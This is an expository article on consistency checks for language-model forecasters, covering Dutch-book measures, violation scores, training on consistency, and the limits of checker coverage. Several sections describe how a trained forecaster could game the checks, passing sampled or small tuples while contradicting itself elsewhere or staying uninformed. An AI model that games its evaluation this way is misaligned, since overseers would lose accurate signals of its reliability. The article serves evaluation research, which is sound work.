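# How a trained forecaster can pass consistency checks without being consistent or informed

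## How consistency checks score a forecaster without knowing the outcomes

Consistency checking evaluates probability forecasts by testing whether they fit together, so it can be done before the outcomes are known. A forecaster here is any system that gives a probability between 0 and 1 for any yes-or-no question about an event. Most recent work concerns language models, which will give a probability for almost any such question. If a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and the chance of no rain at 50%, at least one of the numbers is wrong, because the two should add up to 100%.

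Consistency checking began as a way to test models. Several researchers have since proposed using it to train them, by rewarding a model for contradicting itself less. Whether such training would make a forecaster consistent or knowledgeable depends on what the checks measure.

### Why not wait for the outcome

The usual way to grade a forecaster is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over many questions. Lower is better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. Because the score requires known outcomes, a question about 2035 cannot be graded until 2035, and a conditional question can never be graded if its condition is not met.

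*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is hard to test a model cleanly on past events without knowing what its training data contained, since the model may recall the answer. Some kinds of question also lack useful past cases. Before 2020, for example, there was little to test a pandemic forecaster on.

Outcomes are also a noisy and sparse training reward, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They are noisy because an event with a 60% chance still ends in a yes or no, and sparse because events such as US presidential elections come only once every four years. Training on outcomes works where enough resolved questions exist, and the paper cites improvements of 5 to 10% in Brier score. But after enough passes over the same questions,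 a model may drift towards answering 0% or 100% to everything.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes a way to test models on problems where no human can grade the answer. Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup. To be consistent, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, whether or not the 50% was a good forecast. A violation proves that the forecaster is inconsistent and that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though not which one. Passing any number of checks does not prove that the forecaster is consistent. GPT-4, the strongest language model tested in the paper, had large violations on 11% of the pairs of a question and its negation, and on 59% of the groups of questions that tested Bayes' rule.

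### Coherence and guaranteed profit

A question tuple is a small group of questions whose answers are logically related, such as P, Q and "P and Q". The relation is the logical link among the questions, together with the condition that link puts on their probabilities. For example, the probabilities of P and not-P must sum to 1.

All such conditions follow from a general property called coherence. A forecaster is coherent on a set of questions if at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes reproduces all its answers at once. With two events P and Q, there are four possible outcomes: both happen, only P happens, only Q happens, or neither happens. A distribution gives each outcome a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The probability of "P or Q" is the total weight of the three outcomes in which at least one event happens.

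The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that betting can test whether forecasts are coherent. Each stated probability becomes the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and a bettor can buy or sell tickets at those prices. A Dutch book is a set of these bets that makes the forecaster lose money whatever happens. De Finetti proved that forecasts are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Andrews (2026) stresses that the "if and only if" is valuable because, when no Dutch book exists against a set of answers, no other test can find a contradiction in them.

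If a forecaster gives 0.6 to both P and not-P, the bettor can sell it half a ticket on each for a total of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Exactly one of the two events happens, so the bettor pays out 0.5 and keeps 0.1. The two half tickets add up to one unit of stake, so the guaranteed profit is 0.1 per unit staked. Selling 0.6 of a ticket on P and 0.4 on not-P also brings in 0.6, but leaves no profit if P happens, because the bettor then pays out 0.6. Without a limit on the total stake, the bettor could increase the profit indefinitely by repeatedly doubling every bet.

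Andrews and Sarkar (2026) compute the same quantity for any finite set of questions in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. If pᵢ is the stated probability of event i and bᵢ is the stake on it, negative for a sale, then the bettor's profit in a given outcome is the sum over all i of bᵢ × (xᵢ − pᵢ), where xᵢ is 1 if event i happens and 0 if it does not. The guaranteed profit is the highest worst-case profit the bettor can achieve with stakes whose absolute sizes add up to at most 1. Finding it is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The calculation requires only the forecaster's answers and the logic connecting the questions, so it can be done before anyone knows which events happen.

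The guaranteed profit also equals the distance between the stated forecasts and the nearest coherent ones, where distance is the largest difference on any single question. For stated forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6, the nearest coherent forecasts are 0.5 and 0.5, which differ from them by 0.1 on each question.

Suppose some coherent forecast lies within 0.1 of the stated price on every question. If its probabilities were the true ones, each ticket's fair value would differ from its price by at most 0.1, so a bettor staking one unit could earn at most 0.1 on average. A profit guaranteed in every outcome cannot exceed the average profit, so the bettor can guarantee at most 0.1. Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem of game theory to prove the harder result, that a bettor can always reach this limit.

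In one real case, a model gave probability 0.4000 to a stock's next-day return falling between −1 and 0 (in standard deviations), 0.3833 to its falling between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to its falling between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities sum to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the probability of the wide one. Buying a third of a ticket on each narrow range and selling a third of a ticket on the wide one earns 0.0111 in every outcome. Raising both narrow forecasts and lowering the wide one by the same amount removes the contradiction.

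Measures of this kind are much older than language models. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) credits De Bona and Finger (2015) with a similar equality between distance and sure loss, under a different limit on the stakes.

### From base questions to a violation score

Running such tests at scale requires a checker, a procedure that picks tuples of questions, puts them to the forecaster and scores the violations. Paleka and colleagues built one for language models, and most later discussion refers to it.

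Their checker starts from base questions and builds logically related ones from them. They took 242 base questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, all resolved between May and August 2024. They generated another 2,621 from news articles and used 1,000 of these to compare consistency with accuracy. A language model writes the related questions, such as the negation of P, or "P and Q" when a model has rated P and Q as relevant to each other. Another model call rejects sets of questions whose wording does not match the intended logic, such as a question and its supposed negation whose resolution criteria leave some outcomes covered by neither.

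The forecaster then receives each question in a separate query. When Andrews and Sarkar put fourteen related questions about a stock to the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B in a single query, the guaranteed profit from betting against its forecasts fell almost to zero. When they asked the same questions in separate sessions, its answers clearly contradicted each other. Separate queries are the fairer test because real users ask questions separately.

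Paleka and colleagues use ten relations. In the table, F(P) stands for the probability the forecaster gives to P.

| Check | Questions in the tuple | Condition on the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| NEGATION | P; not P | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 |
| PARAPHRASE | P; Q, equivalent to P | F(P) = F(Q) |
| CONSEQUENCE | P; Q, which follows from P | F(P) ≤ F(Q) |
| AND | P; Q; P and Q | F(P and Q) is at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q), and at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 and 0 |
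| OR | P; Q; P or Q | F(P or Q) is at least the larger of F(P) and F(Q), and at most F(P) + F(Q) and 1 |
| ANDOR | P; Q; P and Q; P or Q | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) |
| BUT | P; Q but not P; P or Q | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) |
| COND | P; Q given P; P and Q | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) |
| CONDCOND | P; Q given P; R given P and Q; all three | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) |
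| EXPEVIDENCE | P; Q; P given Q; P given not Q | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) |

A language model's forecasts vary a little from one run to the next. It might give a candidate 48% in one run and 50% in another, which is not a serious fault, so the score has to grow smoothly with the size of the violation. The main score is also based on a bettor's sure gain, but it limits the betting with a logarithmic market, in which trading moves the price, instead of a cap on stakes. A trader who moves the price of a question from p to p′ receives ln p′ − ln p if the event happens, and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it does not. The violation score is the largest total gain the trader can guarantee across the tuple.

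In the example with P and not-P both at 0.6, the trader moves both prices to 0.5. The trader loses 0.182 on the event that happens and gains 0.223 on the other, for a guaranteed gain of 0.041. For any pair of forecasts a = F(P) and b = F(not P), the score is −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The logarithm makes the score stricter near 0 and 1. The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) both miss a sum of 1 by 0.1, and the earlier measure of Fluri and colleagues gives them the same score. The logarithmic score is about 0.01 for the first pair and about 0.057 for the second. This seems right, because forecasting 1% instead of 11% is a much larger error in odds than forecasting 60% instead of 50%.

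A tuple fails when its score reaches 0.01, which corresponds to giving the two main parties a combined 110% chance of winning a US presidential election. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold is a choice. They also compute a statistical score, which is the number of standard deviations between a tuple and what a consistent but noisy forecaster would produce. By the logarithmic score, OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model, failed 58% of the NEGATION tuples built from forecasting-site questions and 24% of the AND tuples.

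### Why the score looked promising

A measure of contradiction can stand in for accuracy only if the two are correlated. Paleka and colleagues tested this on questions with known answers, using a dozen or so forecasters built from eight language models and excluding any with a Brier score worse than 0.25. The table gives the correlation between each forecaster's average logarithmic violation and its Brier score. Lower is better on both measures, so a positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

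| Check | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| COND | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CONDCOND | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| AND | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| NEGATION | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| PARAPHRASE | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| CONSEQUENCE | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| BUT | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| ANDOR | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| EXPEVIDENCE | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| OR | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

COND and CONDCOND did well on both sets of questions, so their results are less likely to be luck. The correlation for NEGATION, the simplest check, changed sign between the two sets. With so few forecasters, a correlation of −0.36 or 0.20 is compatible with no relationship, so the weaker correlations are little evidence either way.

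The strong correlations may also arise simply because better models are better at both consistency and forecasting, as Paleka and colleagues point out. For comparison, they correlated the same forecasters' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge that doesn't test forecasting. The correlation was 0.55 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined logarithmic score correlates only slightly more strongly with the Brier score, at 0.62 and 0.49, while the statistical score correlates clearly more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66.

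Later evidence supports the same conclusion but leaves the same doubt. Andrews and Sarkar ranked fifteen recent models by guaranteed profit and by Brier score on stock returns, and the two rankings correlated at 0.91. Guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores stayed between 0.197 and 0.216. The models therefore differed far more in coherence than in accuracy. Stock returns are a narrow domain, and several of the models were trained on data from after the test period, which may have affected their accuracy.

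Only consistency checks can score a forecast about the next decade today. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 tuples of questions about events up to 2028. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a stock's return on a single day two, five and ten years ahead, and could report an average guaranteed profit of between 0.007 and 0.008 at each horizon without waiting for the outcomes.

### From a test to a training reward

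Since the score doesn't require outcomes, a developer can compute it on as many questions as a checker can write, which makes it an obvious candidate for a training reward. Paleka and colleagues suggested training models to minimise their violation scores. They also suggested a loop in which a correction procedure makes a model's forecasts more consistent and the model then learns from the corrected forecasts.

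Lee and colleagues propose keeping outcomes as the main reward and adding auxiliary rewards for how a model answers related subquestions. For a question about who will win an election, one subquestion might be whether a candidate will lead the October polls. They reason that a model with real predictive understanding should give consistent forecasts across connected events, while a model that guessed the main answer by luck may not.

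Andrews proposes using the guaranteed profit as a penalty, arguing that it takes little computation, changes continuously with the forecasts, and is zero exactly when they are coherent. Andrews and Sarkar add that it scores a whole set of answers exactly, whereas a learned reward model would add noise. *Sharp and Stable* lists another such proposal, by Dragonevskiy (2026).

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose the broadest version, which is to train language models to be consistent in general, not just in forecasts. They define a function that scores a group of related responses, for example 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not. One of their recipes adds the average of this function, multiplied by an adjustable weight, to the ordinary training objective.

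Most of the researchers who propose training on consistency also warn about its risks. Pres and colleagues expect that a model trained on consistency alone could learn to give answers so cautious that they never conflict, and they want to keep the ordinary objective to prevent this. Andrews says the penalty should supplement other training signals and not serve as an objective by itself. Paleka and colleagues caution that a model might learn to satisfy the metric without forecasting any better. The correlations between consistency and accuracy do little to address these concerns, because they come from models that had not been trained on the score, and training on it directly may weaken its link to accuracy.

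Here, gaming the checker means scoring well on it, intentionally or not, without having the property it is meant to measure. A forecaster can do this in two different ways.

A forecaster can pass a set of consistency checks and still be inconsistent in ways they don't test. Suppose a checker uses only NEGATION, and a forecaster gives 0.6 to P, 0.4 to not-P, 0.6 to Q, 0.4 to not-Q, and 0.7 to "P and Q". Both negation pairs sum to 1, so the forecaster gets a perfect score, even though "P and Q" cannot be more likely than P. A bettor who buys half a ticket on P and sells half a ticket on "P and Q" at these prices makes at least 0.05 in every outcome. Fluri and colleagues recognized early on that one can test and train against only a finite number of consistency metrics, not against the general idea of a consistent picture of the world.

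A forecaster can also be coherent but uninformed, meaning that its probabilities carry no information about what will happen. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one that is certain every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. Its forecasts all follow from a single, absurd distribution, so there is no Dutch book against it, meaning no set of bets that guarantees a profit. Adding questions can expose a hidden contradiction, since the guaranteed profit can only stay the same or rise as the set of questions grows. Against the 150% forecaster, the guaranteed profit would stay at zero however many questions were added, and only comparing its forecasts with actual stock prices would reveal the error.

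## What coverage means and how much a finite sample leaves untested

A checker's coverage is the part of all possible consistency tests that it can run. A coherent forecaster's answers are consistent across every possible question, but a checker uses at most a few thousand, so the value of a perfect score depends on the tests the checker didn't run. A checker can miss a contradiction because of the kinds of relation it tests, the number of questions in each tuple, the base questions it combines, or the wording and context of those questions.

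### Four dimensions of coverage

Different relations put different conditions on the same answers. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) gives an example about the weather. If every day counts as either warm or cold, the probabilities of "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" must add up to the probability of rain. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to warm, 0.4 to cold, 0.5 to rain, and 0.4 to each of the two combinations. The forecaster passes NEGATION, because 0.6 and 0.4 sum to 1, and passes AND, because each combination is within the limits set by the probabilities of its parts. But the two combinations sum to 0.8, which is more than the 0.5 given to rain. A bettor who sells a third of a ticket on each combination and buys a third of a ticket on rain makes 0.1 whatever the weather.

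New questions add conditions that the forecasts must meet. If a checker asks for the probability of "warm or rainy", the answer must equal P(warm) + P(rainy) − P(warm and rainy). Hess and Levine point out that this sum must not exceed 1 even if the checker never asks that question. Paleka and colleagues name two kinds of check that they left out of their ten. In one, the checker asks which of two events is more likely and compares the answer with the two probabilities. In the other, the checker takes a quantity that can only move in one direction, such as a world record, and tests whether forecasts for successive years do the same.

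A contradiction can also involve more questions than any tuple contains. Paleka and colleagues' tuples contain two to four questions, built from at most three base questions. Suppose five candidates compete for an office that only one can win, and a forecaster gives each of them 30%. Any three of these probabilities add up to 90%, which is possible, but all five add up to 150%, which is not. A checker that compares at most three candidates at a time will miss this error. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) grades models at each limit on the number of questions, calculating the most a bettor can be sure to win with bets on at most two questions, at most three, and so on.

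Even with a fixed relation and tuple size, someone has to choose which base questions to combine. The checker might test AND on an election and economic growth, but never on the election and a weightlifting record. A forecaster could then give a 10% chance to the record being broken and a 20% chance to the record being broken *and* a certain candidate winning, yet still get a perfect score.

Consistency varies with subject matter. Dragonevskiy tested the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B on factual statements together with their negations and paraphrases. The median guaranteed profit was 0.000 for statements about capital cities, 0.43 for statements about which of two mountains is higher, and 0.48 for statements about which of two rivers is longer. The maximum for two questions is 0.5, which a bettor can reach when a model gives 100% to both a statement and its negation.

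A forecaster may also answer the same question differently when the wording changes. Dragonevskiy put the same propositions to several small models as yes-or-no questions in Russian and as true-or-false questions in English. Betting on the difference between the two answers earned an average guaranteed profit of 0.151 against the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.021 against the 3-billion model, and 0.064 against the 7-billion model. For the 7-billion model, 13% of propositions yielded more than 0.25, but a checker that used only one format would have missed most of this inconsistency, because the median profit within a single format was only 0.0001.

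The number of contradictions a check finds also depends on whether the questions share a conversation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, built 30 small sets of forecasting questions, ten for each of three conditions: equivalent wordings must get equal probabilities, the probabilities of exhaustive alternatives must sum to 1, and an event cannot be more likely than a broader event that includes it. When they asked each question in its own conversation, more than half the sets produced a contradiction for almost every combination of model and condition. When they asked all the questions of a set in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. The samples are small, but the gap is wide. A checker that asked each set in one conversation would miss most of the contradictions that appear when the questions are asked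 separately.

Andrews recommends describing each problem in several ways and penalising any contradiction among the answers. This covers more wordings but cannot cover them all, since there is no full list of ways to ask a question.

### Counting the possible tests

The number of possible checks multiplies across questions, relations and wordings. From 1,000 base questions, a checker can form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs and 1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000 triples. Each pair can be used in several relations, including AND, OR and COND. An AND tuple contains three questions, so if each has ten possible wordings, every pair yields 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 AND tuples, for a total of almost 500 million.

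A single linear program covering all 1,000 questions would remove the need to choose tuples. But it would need a weight for every possible outcome, and 1,000 logically independent yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ outcomes, a 302-digit number. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

Actual checkers work on a far smaller scale. Paleka and colleagues tested most of their forecasters on 5,000 tuples, 500 for each of the ten relations.

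### What a sample without violations proves

Random sampling can show that contradictions are rare. Suppose a checker draws 5,000 triples at random and finds no contradiction. If a share *q* of all triples were contradictory, the chance of drawing none of them would be (1 − *q*)⁵⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *q* is 1 − 0.05^(1/5000), or about 0.06%, and lower for any larger *q*, so 0.06% is the 95% upper bound on the share of contradictory triples. If *n* independent cases contain no instance of the problem being checked for, the upper bound at confidence level 1 − α is 1 − α^(1/*n*), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for medical trials.

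For more than about 30 cases, the 95% bound is close to 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications. If a complication has not occurred in 300 operations, for example, its true rate could still be as high as 1%.

The table applies the rule to combinations of 1,000 base questions.

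| Base questions combined | Possible combinations | Bad combinations still possible after 5,000 clean draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | about 300 |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | about 100,000 |
| 4 | 41,417,124,750 | about 25 million |

Under a bound of 0.06%, at most about one triple in 1,700 would be contradictory. That is reassuring for someone who asks questions at random, but much less so if a bettor can choose the questions, because there could be 100,000 contradictory triples and the bettor needs only one. If only one triple were contradictory, a checker sampling at random would have to test 95% of all triples, about 158 million, to be 95% sure of finding it, though a targeted search might find it much sooner.

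For the bound to hold, the checker must draw its triples at random from the whole set, and the forecaster must not have trained on the triples drawn.

Training on the tested triples can make the bound worthless. A forecaster could learn consistent answers to 5,000 particular triples and contradict itself on all the others. If the checker tests those same 5,000, it finds no violations, and the formula puts the share of bad triples at no more than 0.06% when the true share is 99.997%.

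A fresh random draw would expose this forecaster. It would also restore the bound for any trained forecaster, if it came from the whole set. But a developer may well write new base questions and keep the same relations and wordings. Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a penalty for contradictions between a statement and its negation, and between the two question formats. On statements not used in training, the median profit from negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003. The training did not include conjunctions ("P and Q"), and the mean profit from them hardly changed, from 0.070 to 0.069. A clean test on new negations therefore supports a bound only for negations.

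### The cost of asking sensible questions

Drawing from the whole set is also difficult because most random combinations of questions make little sense. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030, given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows 40% by 2040. To avoid such questions, they ranked 2,000 candidate combinations by relevance and kept the top 200 for each relation that combines base questions.

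A language model scored each combination from 0 to 10, where 10 meant a question that could plausibly appear on a forecasting site. Its prompt included an instruction to first think of reasons why someone might care about the combination. The prompt also gave an example of a good combination, Donald Trump winning the 2024 election and US economic growth above 3.5% in 2025, which was good because the election might affect growth. The bad example combined Trump's victory with a new men's deadlift record.

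This is a sensible use of a limited budget, because people rarely ask absurd questions and a model's answers to them may reveal little about its answers to ordinary ones. The filter also isn't very strict, since one published tuple combines the space industry's annual revenue with a Democratic majority in the House of Representatives.

The filter predictably leaves less closely related pairs untested. The 242 questions from forecasting sites form 29,161 pairs, and the filter keeps only 200 of them, less than 1%, which a language model considers closely related. If the 2,000 candidates are a random draw from all the pairs, the 200 represent roughly the most relevant tenth. Two hundred clean results would then put a bound of 1.5% on the violation rate within that tenth, but no bound on the rate in the other nine tenths.

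The laws of probability apply just as strictly to unrelated questions as to related ones. But a model that trains only on filtered tuples gets no direct reward for being consistent across unrelated questions, such as one about an election and one about a deadlift record, so its answers there could become less consistent without affecting its score. Anyone who has read the scoring prompt could guess where to look for these inconsistencies.

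A checker could reduce this problem by using some of its checks on unfiltered pairs, including the absurd ones. If it tested 300 random pairs for a relation and found no violations, the bound on the violation rate across all pairs would be 1%. Paleka and colleagues suggest sampling relations instead of pairs, choosing a few at random for each question. Training could then use more relations with little extra compute, but the filter would still determine which base questions are combined.

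### Testing every implication of fourteen questions

Andrews and Sarkar avoid sampling tuples by fixing a small set of questions and testing everything that follows from it. They drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks on each date, for 100 stock-days. Their prompt shows a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and asks about the next day's return. They divide returns into four ranges, with edges at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. An event can include or exclude each range, which makes 2⁴ = 16 events. Excluding the impossible and certain events leaves 14 questions, such as whether the return will fall in the lowest range, or in either middle range.

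GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, with a mean guaranteed profit of 0.002 against it. Even so, the profit reached 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and 0.01 on six. Rounding can't explain this, because the prompt asks for four decimal places and rounding at that level creates a profit of at most 0.00005. Randomness explains little of it, since 95% of this model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 differed reliably in guaranteed profit, but only 32 in Brier score.

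Adding a question to the set never lowers the guaranteed profit, because a bettor can stake nothing on the new question and keep the old profit, or use the new question to find a better set of bets. The distance to the nearest coherent forecasts cannot shrink either, because those forecasts now have to match one more answer.

This holds only if the earlier answers stay the same, and only because guaranteed profit is a maximum. An average or a median over many tuples can fall when a checker adds easy ones. In Dragonevskiy's tests of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the median profit was 0.024 for several relations pooled together and 0.472 for negations in the Russian format.

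Andrews and Sarkar's test with two stocks shows that questions linking the stocks can reveal more inconsistency. If a checker only pools the 14 questions about each stock, the profit equals the larger of the two separate profits, because nothing links the two sets and the bettor puts the whole stake on the more profitable one. Adding 16 joint questions, one for each combination of the two stocks' ranges, raised the profit by another 0.0024 on average, which is more than GPT-OSS-120B's entire profit in the single-stock test. Questions linking several days also raised the profit.

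The increase might have come simply from asking more questions, so another comparison used sets of equal size. Each set had four questions about the range of stock A and four joint questions about stocks A and B. In the "linked" sets, the joint questions paired one range of A with each of B's four ranges, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range of A. In the "dispersed" sets, each joint question used a different range of A, so this constraint did not apply. The profit was 0.00097 higher for the linked sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison across two days. Each question goes to a separate session, so the other questions in the set cannot influence the answer. The linked sets therefore revealed contradictions that the dispersed sets could not.

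Andrews and Sarkar describe their method as exhaustive for a fixed set of events. For the 14 questions about one stock, the linear program covers every relation among them and every tuple size up to 14.

That coverage is limited to the set. Two stocks with four ranges each have 16 joint outcomes, so there are 2¹⁶ − 2 = 65,534 possible questions. The two-stock test includes 44 of them. Because those 44 include all 16 joint outcomes, coherent answers to them would determine what the other 65,490 answers ought to be, but the model might still answer differently. The test also leaves out ranges with other boundaries, other stocks, and subjects outside the stock market.

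### The same questions in a different prompt

Even for the same 14 questions, the result depends on the prompt, as the near-zero profit from a single query showed. With GPT-OSS-120B, asking about an event and its complement together also lowered the profit, but pairing events with a looser logical connection raised it. Adding a summary of how often past returns fell in each range lowered the profit. Adding a news headline about the company raised it, as did instructions to start from those past frequencies and then apply judgment.

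Irrelevant remarks could increase the profit about tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven short notes from the person asking, and most of them made the answers significantly less coherent. These included notes that the person had drunk coffee that morning, had a phone battery at 70%, or was scared of what the stock might do. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and from a self-described non-expert's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The second note may have had this effect because the model moves its answer towards 70% whichever question it gets, so the probabilities of an event and its complement would add up to more than 1.

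People often include such remarks when they talk to a chatbot, so a good score on plain prompts is weak evidence of consistency in ordinary use. Andrews and Sarkar ran these prompt experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B and caution that the ranking of the 15 models might change under other prompts.

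## Forecasts that pass every small group of questions and fail on a larger one

A checker that compares only three candidates at a time misses the contradiction in giving five rivals a 30% chance each. Raising the limit to five would catch that case, but for any limit, some forecasts pass the check on every group up to that size and are inconsistent on a larger one. How much a bettor can win from such forecasts depends on the kind of question.

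### Mutually exclusive events

Suppose A, B and C compete for an office that only one can win. A forecaster gives each candidate a 1/2 chance of winning, and correctly gives each pair a 0 chance of both winning.

Every pair of candidates passes the checks. For A and B, the forecaster gives 1/2 for each candidate, 0 for both and 1 for "A or B". A distribution with half its weight on A winning and half on B winning reproduces all these answers. AND allows 0 for both because 1/2 + 1/2 − 1 = 0, and ANDOR holds because 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 + 0. If the forecaster also gives B no chance given that A wins, COND holds because 1/2 × 0 = 0. The other pairs pass in the same way, but each needs its own distribution. The one that fits A and B leaves no chance for C, whom the forecaster also gives a chance of 1/2.

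A bettor who sells a third of a ticket on each candidate takes in 3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2. At most one candidate wins, so the bettor pays out at most 1/3 and keeps at least 1/6. No other bet guarantees more, because forecasts of 1/3 for each candidate are coherent and differ from the stated ones by only 1/6.

This profit relies on knowing that only one candidate can win. If the checker treats A, B and C as unrelated events, and the only sign that they exclude each other is the forecaster's zero probability for each pair, the bettor must also allow for two of them happening together. The bettor then does best by selling a sixth of a ticket on each event and buying a sixth of a ticket on each pair, for a guaranteed profit of 1/12.

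The same construction passes a checker that tests groups of up to *k* events. Take *k* + 1 mutually exclusive events and give each a probability of 1/*k*. Any *k* of them add up to exactly 1, so a distribution with weight 1/*k* on each fits them. All *k* + 1 add up to more than 1. Selling 1/(*k* + 1) of a ticket on each brings in 1/*k* and pays out at most 1/(*k* + 1), for a guaranteed profit of 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1) = 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)). If the forecaster gives 1/*k* to each of a larger number *n* of exclusive events, selling 1/*n* of a ticket on each guarantees a profit of 1/*k* − 1/*n*.

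| Largest group tested (*k*) | Forecast for each event | Profit with *k* + 1 events | Profit with 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/6, or 0.167 | 0.490 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1/30, or 0.033 | 0.190 |
| 9 | 1/9 | 1/90, or 0.011 | 0.101 |

The hidden violation in this family shrinks as the checker tests larger groups. With 23 events and groups of up to *k* = 22, the violation allows a profit of about 0.002, the same as the average profit against GPT-OSS-120B on stock returns. Adding events without changing *k* raises the profit, but never above 1/*k*.

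The loss is still considerable at the group sizes that checkers use today. Paleka and colleagues build each tuple from at most three base questions, so a forecaster that gives 1/3 to each of four rival candidates can satisfy all ten of their relations exactly and still lose 1/12 (about 0.083) per unit staked.

Whether this family of forecasts fails a check depends on how many events the questions cover, not on how many questions there are. With three candidates at 1/2 each, the forecaster gives 1 to "A or B" and 1/2 to C. These two questions cover all three events, and a bettor can earn 1/4 from them. A checker can therefore cover a large group of events with only a few questions at a time, by asking about "A or B", then "A or B or C", and so on, and testing each answer against the one before.

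### Contradictions that stay large

Other families offer no such comfort. A parity statement says whether the number of events that happen, out of a named group, will be odd or even. "An odd number of A, B and C will happen" is true if exactly one of them happens or if all three do. Consider four statements about six events:

- An odd number of A, B and C will happen.
- An odd number of A, D and E will happen.
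- An odd number of B, D and F will happen.
- An even number of C, E and F will happen.

Any three of these statements can be true together, but all four cannot. Each event appears in two statements, so adding the four counts includes every event twice and gives an even total. If all four statements were true, three counts would be odd and one even, which would make the total odd. A forecaster that gives each statement a probability of 1 still passes every test on three of them. A bettor who sells the forecaster a quarter of a ticket on each statement takes in 1, pays out at most 3/4 and keeps at least 1/4. This guaranteed loss is three times what the forecaster would lose, at the same stakes, by giving each of four mutually exclusive events a probability of 1/3, which also passes every test on three.

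In large systems the loss approaches 1/2. Suppose someone writes 140,000 statements about 1,000 unrelated events. Each statement says that an odd or even number of ten randomly chosen events will happen, with a coin toss deciding between "odd" and "even". In any one outcome, each statement has an even chance of being true, and the chance that more than 55% of them are true is at most e^(−2 × 0.05² × 140,000) = e^(−700). Since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ outcomes, or about e^693, the chance that at least one of them makes more than 55% of the statements true is at most about e^(−7), or 0.1%.

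Yet small groups of these statements almost never conflict. If a contradiction needs every statement in a group, each event must appear an even number of times, as in the four statements above. If an event appeared in only one statement, changing whether it happens would make that statement true without affecting the others. Forty statements about ten events each contain 400 mentions, so a contradiction that needed all forty could involve at most 200 different events. Forty random statements typically mention about 330. The chance that the system contains any contradictory group of 40 or fewer statements is below one in a million.

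A forecaster can give probability 1 to every statement and 1/2 to every single event. For any 40 statements, the uniform distribution over the outcomes in which all 40 are true gives the same probabilities, including 1/2 for each event. The forecaster therefore passes every test that uses at most 40 of the statements and any of the single events. But a bettor who sells the forecaster equal bets on all 140,000 statements, for a total of 1, pays out at most 0.55 and keeps at least 0.45. The guaranteed profit could never exceed 0.5, because answering 1/2 to everything would be coherent. If the events are mutually exclusive, a forecaster that passes the tests on every group of 40 can be forced to lose at most 1/40, or 0.025.

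*Linear Level Lasserre Lower Bounds for Certain k-CSPs* (Schoenebeck, 2008) proves the general result, which comes from the theory of computation, for random parity statements about three or more events each. For any small margin δ, if the system is large enough and has enough statements per event, then almost certainly no outcome makes more than a share 1/2 + δ of the statements true, yet the statements in any group can all be true together as long as the group's size is at most some fixed fraction of the number of events. A checker can therefore use tuples that grow in proportion to the number of events and still find no inconsistency.

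The fraction is small when δ is small, and it also depends on how many statements the forecaster commits to. For statements about three events each, Schoenebeck's bound covers groups of size proportional to *n*, the number of events, if the number of statements is also proportional to *n*. If that number grows as *n*^1.25, the bound covers only groups of size proportional to the square root of *n*.

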